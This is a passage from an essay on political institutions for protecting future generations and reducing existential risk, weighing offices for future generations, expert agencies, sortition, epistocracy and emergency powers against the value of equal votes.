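| Ordinary members who favoured it at the end | 28% | 54% |

The second row shows that the representatives followed their own instructions and also influenced other people. About 70% of the representatives ended up favouring the sustainable option.

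The difference of 32 percentage points is large but imprecise. Treating the 60 groups as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 56 points, and the true uncertainty is greater because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The sacrifice was also small, at 300 yen (about $3) a person, and was certain to benefit the next group, whereas people who pay for protection against an engineered pandemic will probably never know whether it did anything.

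The method has since been used outside the laboratory. In 2015 the town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, and these groups gave more weight to difficult projects with distant benefits. The town later made future design part of its policymaking. A town can use it to plan pipes and public buildings, whose future condition engineers can predict fairly well. But someone asked to speak for the people of 2060 about AI would have to guess what those people would want and know.

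### Offices for future generations

Some countries have given the job of representing the future to a permanent office.

| Body | Main powers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Studies long-term issues and drafts parliament's reply to the government's report on the future | Started in 1993 and became permanent in 2000 |
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations | Could demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to prepare comments | Had no commissioner after 2006, and parliament abolished it in 2010 |
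| Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations | Could investigate complaints, intervene against environmental damage and go to court | Began work in 2008 and lost its independence in 2012 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations they must answer | Created by a 2015 law |

The Finnish committee consists of 17 members of parliament, who face re-election. It mostly chooses its own subjects and rarely handles bills, so it doesn't threaten ministers or other committees. That has probably helped it survive, but it also makes the committee's effect on policy hard to trace.

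Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, had no veto, but he could delay a bill by asking for time to comment on it, which gave his office some bargaining power. Members of parliament complained about the office's cost and its interference in their work, and they did not replace Shoham when his term ended.

Hungary's commissioner for future generations had stronger powers and dealt mainly with the environment. After the Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, it wrote a new constitution and merged the office with those of other ombudsmen. The commissioner became a deputy with fewer independent powers. Fidesz was weakening many checks on its authority at the time, so the change doesn't show that it objected to protecting future generations in particular.

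Welsh public bodies have to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and they need a good reason to reject the future generations commissioner's recommendations. The commissioner cannot block a decision or fine anyone. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. The first minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear how much difference Howe made.

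Four cases are too few to prove that strong offices fail and weak ones last. The pattern is plausible, though, because politicians have a reason to abolish an office that can stop them from doing what they want. These cases also provide little evidence about existential risk, since the offices have spent most of their time on the environment, health and planning.

### Expert agencies

Central banks are the usual model for a powerful body that elected politicians do not control. A government can gain votes by keeping interest rates low before an election, although prices rise afterwards. Many countries therefore let an independent bank set interest rates. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and did not clearly grow more slowly. The banks' independence may not account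 for all of the difference in inflation, because voters who strongly dislike inflation may demand both an independent bank and stable prices.

Elected politicians can set a central bank's inflation target and check the inflation figures every month. No such figure exists for extinction risk. An agency could greatly reduce the risk or waste its whole budget, and the public would probably see no catastrophe either way.

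Nuclear safety is a closer comparison. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split these jobs in 1974, partly because they conflicted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation, has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. In 1986 it adopted a public safety goal that, for people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the goal is a risk of at most 5 in 10 million a year.

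Such a limit separates the value judgement from the technical one. A legislature or citizens' assembly could choose the 0.1%, and engineers could then use the failure rates of a reactor's parts to estimate whether the reactor meets it. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for an advanced AI system, so an AI agency would have to rely much more on its officials' judgement, which would give the public less to check.

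Formal independence also depends on politicians respecting it. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the nuclear commission, without giving a reason.

### John and MacAskill's proposals

John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, make the best-known case for combining several such bodies. They are longtermists, philosophers who think that improving the distant future matters enormously because most people will probably live then. They attribute short-termism, the tendency to give too little weight to effects beyond the present term or generation, to ignorance about the future, weak motivation to care about it, and institutions that reward quick results. They treat impatience as an important part of this weak motivation, whereas Jacobs and Matthews found that voters preferred early benefits largely because they doubted that later ones would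 arrive.

Their first proposal is for independent research institutes inside government. One precedent is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress closed it despite this record.

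The second is a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens who would advise on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary. They would have no campaigns to finance, and they could choose their own subjects and call experts.

The third proposal would require lawmakers to publish the expected long-term effects of major bills. A British bill proposed something similar in 2020, with a horizon of at least 25 years, but it did not become law. John and MacAskill would set no time limit, and they suggest that legislators might have to pay an insurance premium for the expected damage. Opponents could use these reports to delay bills, as they have often used environmental assessments to delay projects, including useful ones. Long-term forecasts would be easier to dispute than environmental assessments, so an independent institute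 might have to write them.

The fourth and most radical proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Its members would be randomly selected citizens, some of them experts, and no bill could become law without its approval. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and think it would need a more future-minded culture than any country has today.

### Accountability and repeal

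Future people cannot vote out a representative who serves them badly. They also cannot say what they want, so both sides of a dispute can claim to speak for them. One representative might want to slow AI down to reduce the risk of extinction, and another might want to speed it up so that later generations inherit better medicine. Present citizens might also lose trust in a government that lets someone overrule them in the name of people who don't exist yet.

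John and MacAskill propose setting upper-house members' pensions decades later, according to how well their decisions turned out. This could work for public debt or the state of the railways, but it would work poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose one house lets the yearly risk of a catastrophe stay at 0.1% and another halves it. Over 30 years, the chance of avoiding disaster is 97.0% under the first and 98.5% under the second, so both would almost certainly receive the same pension.

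Pensions could instead depend on measurable things, such as how quickly a country can produce a new vaccine. But whoever chose the measures would hold much of the power, and industries would have good reason to influence the choice. This is less of a problem with a futures assembly, because elected politicians can reject its advice and answer to voters for doing so.

A later majority can also repeal almost any reform. John and MacAskill take the Israeli and Hungarian cases as a sign that offices with decisive powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government. They would therefore start with advisory bodies and build support for stronger ones. Advisory bodies are less likely to be abolished early, but they have little power to stop a dangerous policy. Writing a stronger body into the constitution would protect it better, but would also make it harder to remove if it misjudged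 a danger or came under the control of the industry it was meant to restrain.

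## Arguments for giving voters less power over existential risk, and replies

Most citizens' assemblies and offices for future generations leave everyone's vote equal. Porter and Gibbons argue that justice may not require equal votes, because nobody knows whether democracy is the safest way to govern dangers that could end humanity. Other writers think concentrated power is itself one of those dangers. Many philosophers also believe governments owe people an equal vote even if another system would make somewhat better decisions.

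### The argument from Rawls

The argument starts from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents, religion or generation. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he concluded that they would guarantee everyone the same basic liberties, including an equal right to vote and hold office. Porter and Gibbons think these imaginary choosers would have reason to leave the equal vote off the list:

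1. The choosers do not know which generation they belong to, so they want principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.
2. No generation would want earlier ones to have followed principles that left it facing a high risk of extinction or permanent oppression.
3. Most of these dangers are distant, unlikely and technical. Democracies handle such problems badly because voters know little, reason carelessly about politics and elect politicians who favour quick results.
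4. Some other system that respects people's remaining liberties might suffer less from these weaknesses.
5. Nobody knows which system keeps existential risk lowest, and societies can probably find out only by trying several.
6. The choosers therefore have reason not to make equal votes a requirement of justice, so that societies may experiment.

The evidence supports step 3 only in part. Voters know little about these dangers and seldom reward prevention. But people backed spending on prevention when researchers told them about it, and Jacobs and Matthews found more distrust of long-term promises than impatience.

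Porter and Gibbons also limit their conclusion. They say only that existential risk gives the choosers a significant reason to drop the requirement, though other reasons might outweigh it. They leave open whether any system is safer than democracy. They keep the rest of Rawls's principles, including freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, which would rule out a dictatorship. Any inequality in political power would also have to benefit the people with less of it.

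The philosopher Huemer (2020) makes a broader argument, which gives a reason to limit civil liberties as well as voting power. He thinks political freedom has been almost entirely good for humanity so far, but that combining it with powerful technology creates existential risk.

### Wise crowds and democratic reforms

Defenders of democracy might answer that a large electorate can decide well even if most of its members know little. The jury theorem supports this only if voters are right more than half the time, and Porter and Gibbons doubt that they are on these questions. They also think a diverse group beats a group of experts only if its members are competent enough. Voters could follow well-informed parties or journalists instead, but most people have little reason to make the effort to find reliable ones.

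Proponents of giving voters less power also argue that the right policy on existential risk is usually not on the ballot. The 2026 midterms support this claim, since about half of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy. But this is a complaint about what parties offer, and a smaller, better-informed electorate would face the same ballot.

Today's autocracies have a worse record than democracies, but they lack the liberties that Porter and Gibbons want to keep, so we can learn little from the comparison about a liberal system without equal votes. There have been a few partial examples of such a system, and one is discouraging. Between 1845 and 1852, about a million people died of hunger and disease in Ireland, which was then part of the United Kingdom. The UK had a powerful parliament, independent courts and newspapers that reported the starvation, but very few Irish people could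 vote. British rule in Ireland had other faults too, so the case is only suggestive.

Another objection is that reforms could fix democracy's short-termism. The proposals include constitutional protection for future generations, quotas for young legislators, extra weight for young people's votes, and legislative chambers chosen by lottery. Porter and Gibbons answer that a government can care more about the future without understanding it any better. Such reforms might replace "ignorant and irrational short-termism with ignorant and irrational long-termism". Giving young people's votes extra weight would also abandon political equality, so nobody can defend political equality by proposing that reform.

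They prefer the chambers chosen by lottery, because the members could hear experts and deliberate. But they suggest that a chamber might do better if it screened out especially ignorant people. That is possible, but they cite no trial in which screening improved a chamber's decisions.

### Experiments that cannot be undone

It is doubtful whether any political system, including democracy, always minimises existential risk. Porter and Gibbons think this doubt is a reason to keep options open. They compare people choosing a system to a man who has to bet on several races before he can study the horses, and who sees one of them limp past with three legs in casts. The horse might still win, but he has reason to doubt it. Unlike most people who lose a bet, however, a society that gives a small group permanent control cannot try again.

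By Porter and Gibbons's own definition, permanent worldwide oppression is an existential catastrophe, so an experiment can raise existential risk as well as lower it. Suppose that democracy leaves a 6% chance of extinction this century. A rival system has a one-in-four chance of cutting this to 4%, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected gain is

0.25 × 2 = 0.5 percentage points.

Adopting the rival system makes humanity less safe if it brings more than a 0.5% chance of permanent worldwide tyranny. This figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

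A small country's experiment is very unlikely to lead to worldwide tyranny, but it would also do little to reduce the world's risk. Its main value would be what other countries learned from it, and they would learn slowly, because a few years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the experiment had worked.

Porter and Gibbons do not say how long an experiment should last or what would count as success, and the experiment's safety depends heavily on both. Elections normally let people end a policy that has failed. But if some people had lost their votes, those who still had power would decide whether the experiment had failed, and they would have a reason to say it had not.

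A safer trial would cover one subject, such as licensing laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and would expire after a few years unless the whole electorate voted to renew it. Doubt about democracy is a good reason for trials like this, but a much weaker reason for a national government without equal votes, because voters might never get their power back.

### Votes for the knowledgeable

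Porter and Gibbons mention one alternative, epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge. They cite the philosopher Jason Brennan, who describes several versions in *Against Democracy* (2016). A country could require voters to pass a test, give extra votes to the well informed, or let a council of knowledgeable citizens veto laws. Until the late 1940s, Britain had a mild version in which graduates of certain universities had a second vote.

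A common objection is that the people who passed a test would not represent everyone else. Suppose a country has a richer and a poorer group of equal size, and 60% of the richer group pass but only 30% of the poorer group do. The government proposes a virus laboratory in a poor district, which 30% of the richer group and 80% of the poorer group oppose. If everyone votes, 55% oppose the laboratory and it is not built. If only those who passed can vote, and they hold the same views as the rest of their group, opposition falls to 47% and the laboratory is built.

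Brennan replies that badly informed voters often cannot tell which policies serve their interests. This is less convincing when the harm is easy to see, as with a laboratory next door. One version of his proposal avoids the problem by counting everybody. Officials would record people's preferences, background and political knowledge, then calculate what an equally diverse but well-informed public would want.

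Even then, somebody has to decide what counts as knowledge, and that problem is harder to fix. Southern American states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting until Congress intervened in 1965. AI safety researchers and people in the AI industry disagree about how serious the catastrophic risks are, and whichever group wrote the test could mark the other's view as ignorance.

### Legislatures chosen by lottery

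Guerrero (2024) argues in *Lottocracy* that elections give politicians short-term incentives, which lead them to play down long-term catastrophic dangers. He would abolish elections and choose legislators by sortition, a lottery of the whole adult population. A review of the book in Boston Review, also titled *Lottocracy*, describes how this would work in the United States. Twenty legislatures of 450 people would each handle a single subject, such as water. Members would serve for three years and be paid at least $100,000 a year. They would choose which proposals to consider, hear from experts and people affected, deliberate, and vote on laws.

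In another review of the book, the philosopher Greene (2026) puts a person's lifetime chance of serving at roughly 12%. The national legislatures would need 3,000 new members a year from about 260 million adults, which gives each person less than a 0.1% chance over 60 years. Most of the 12% must therefore come from other bodies, presumably state and local ones.

The system would remove two of the weaknesses that Porter and Gibbons describe. Members could not seek re-election, and they would have a good reason to study their subject, because one vote in 450 matters far more than one in millions. But three years may not be long enough to learn it. Boston Review reports that 54% of Americans read at a sixth-grade level, about that of a twelve-year-old, and questions whether such members could learn to judge expert testimony on complex subjects. It also predicts that industries would influence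 which proposals reach the members, since few others would have the time and money to prepare any.

One question in the review is why a country that can identify real experts should not let them govern, much as people let engineers design bridges. A fair answer for existential risk is that specialists disagree widely about the chance of extinction, whereas engineers agree on what makes a bridge safe. The choice of how much risk to accept also depends on values.

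The most serious objection is that citizens could no longer remove the people who govern them. The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, quoted in Boston Review, point out that voters who choose between parties also choose the general direction of policy. Greene adds that mass movements would have no obvious outlet. Campaigners against nuclear testing in the early 1960s could threaten senators with defeat. Under Guerrero's system, such campaigners could only try to persuade members of the relevant legislature and, if that failed, wait for the next lottery.

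### Emergency powers

A government might instead keep elections in normal times and suspend some democratic rules in an emergency. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, argues that this can be legitimate. He distinguishes "foundational" legitimacy, which depends on whether a government can keep its citizens safe now and in the future, from "contingent" legitimacy, which depends on whether it uses its power in ways people find acceptable. Today, acceptable use usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. When the two kinds of legitimacy conflict, Mittiga puts safety first, because nobody can enjoy democracy or rights in a society that has collapsed.

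Mittiga thinks climate change may create such a conflict. A government might then restrict meat-eating, censor climate disinformation, keep people with a history of climate denial out of office, or overturn referendums that rejected carbon taxes. These measures would have to be necessary, reasonably likely to work, and no broader than the danger requires. He presents this as a warning to act before such powers become necessary. He denies that good climate policy alone could make a fully authoritarian government like China's legitimate.

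Lazar and Wallace (2025) object in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* that climate change is a crisis but not an emergency in the legal sense. Emergency powers are for sudden, temporary dangers that leave no time to pass laws. Parliaments have had decades to deal with climate change, so a leader who bypasses them is overriding a democratic choice. In Germany's Weimar Republic, leaders used emergency decrees so often that rule by decree came to seem normal, which made Hitler's takeover easier. Lazar and Wallace also doubt that a climate-minded autocrat would keep power or get accurate information. They report that local officials in China have switched off air-pollution monitors when the readings rose.

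Mittiga replies in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025) with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century unless countries start decades of work now. He thinks this is clearly an emergency, even though the danger is neither sudden nor brief. He denies advocating authoritarian rule and calls for citizens' assemblies with legal authority over climate policy. Lazar and Wallace, in *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), insist that eco-authoritarianism is a real position, not a straw man.

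The asteroid example shows that a slow danger can be an emergency in the everyday sense, but not that governments need special powers to deal with it. Several decades are long enough to pass ordinary laws, as Congress did for the real asteroid search. The case for emergency powers is stronger when hours matter, for example after an engineered pathogen escapes from a laboratory. Both sides could accept temporary powers then, as long as courts and legislators reviewed them.

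Less democracy may not even help with the climate. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) argues that the type of government is not the main obstacle, because fossil-fuel interests can capture policy in both democracies and autocracies. ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* uses Mittiga's own terms to reach the opposite conclusion from his, that Western states have failed on climate because they are not democratic enough.

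### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

If experts on existential risk had more power, their values would matter as well as their knowledge. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this small field does not represent humanity. Most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of the money. Its most influential writings combine three uncommon views:

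- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever live.
- **Strong longtermism:** in some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the far future.
- **Transhumanism:** it is valuable to use technology to go beyond present human nature.

These views affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom has described failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would include a future in which people lived sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major technological progress. Many voters would call that future a success, but a council of specialists who shared Bostrom's view might impose dangerous technology on them to avoid it.

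Cremer and Kemp also fear that rulers will use the threat of extinction to justify extreme measures. Bostrom has considered a hypothetical world in which new inventions let small groups destroy civilisation. He suggested that one possible defence would be to make everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could send police to stop an attack. An aspiring dictator could borrow this idea for use in the real world.

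Such measures can also fail to make people safer. Cremer and Kemp cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. But governments may use more of these provisions because many people are dying.

Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to put proposals for reducing existential risk before citizens' assemblies and then the wider public. This would be fairer, since everybody bears the risk. They also expect diverse groups to judge better than experts, but they rely on Hong and Page's theorem, which is weak evidence about electorates. Their best practical argument is that voters can block extreme plans. Few people would agree to sacrifice a billion lives for a tiny increase in the chance of a distant utopia, because they could be among those killed.

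Voters are less reliable at restraining the use of dangerous technology when the victims live abroad. Cremer and Kemp cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons. But in a survey experiment published in 2017 by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 2 million civilians. The alternative was a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

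### Tyranny that lasts

Past tyrannies ended when rulers died without a secure successor, lost wars, or lost the loyalty of people who could see that life was better elsewhere. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Caplan argued that a world government could remove foreign rivals and examples of better lives abroad, while new technology could help rulers watch their subjects and stay in power. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a worldwide totalitarian government would arise within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000.

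Some tools for preventing extinction would also help a tyrant. For example, a surveillance system that could stop anyone from making a pathogen could also stop anyone from organising an opposition. Equal votes don't fully protect against tyranny, because voters sometimes elect leaders who dismantle democracy. But voters can still remove such a leader before he finishes, which they couldn't do if they had already lost their votes.

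The weight this danger deserves depends partly on values. In the earlier example, someone who thought permanent tyranny was half as bad as extinction would accept up to a 1% chance of tyranny instead of 0.5%. Specialists have no particular authority on that comparison, so it would be odd to let them make it for everyone else.

Cremer and Kemp, as well as Huemer, point to a case where concern for safety has already concentrated power, the American president's authority to launch nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war helped to justify giving this power to one person, but it means that one person's mistake could start a nuclear war.

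### Equal votes whatever the results

The arguments so far judge a political system by its results. Many philosophers think people have a right to an equal vote even if another system would make better decisions. Mittiga summarises two versions of this view. Allen Buchanan argues that nobody may rule over equals unless each of them has an equal say in who rules. Thomas Christiano thinks democracy is the fairest way for equals to settle their disagreements. He argues that people's own lives partly shape how they see justice, so a state that gives one group more votes treats everyone else's judgement and interests as less important.

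On this view, knowledge alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know better than a patient what the patient should eat, but has no right to control the patient's diet.

Porter and Gibbons reply that unequal power need not be an insult. Judges have far more say than other citizens over what a constitution means, and Rawls himself thought this could be just. The comparison is imperfect, because elected politicians usually appoint the judges and can often amend the constitution. Citizens therefore keep some control over judges through their equal votes, and a citizen who lost the vote would lose that control too.

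A right to an equal vote need not be absolute. Few people would insist on an equal vote if the only alternative were near-certain extinction. But nobody can show that another system would reduce the risk even from 6% to 5%. People who value an equal say can reasonably ask for strong evidence that another system would be safer before they give it up, but Porter and Gibbons offer only doubt about democracy.

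The principle that people should have a say over dangers that could kill them is also a reason to want international agreements in addition to national elections. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if an American laboratory or AI company could cause human extinction, the other 96% have no vote on how the United States regulates it.

Finally, somebody would have to approve giving voters less power. Legislatures can already give technical decisions to an expert agency and take them back if it performs badly. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democratic reforms will go far enough, because voters do not understand the danger. But voters who will not support a safety agency are unlikely to give up their votes to deal with the same danger. A government that took their votes without their consent would be seizing power in a way that makes lasting tyranny more likely.
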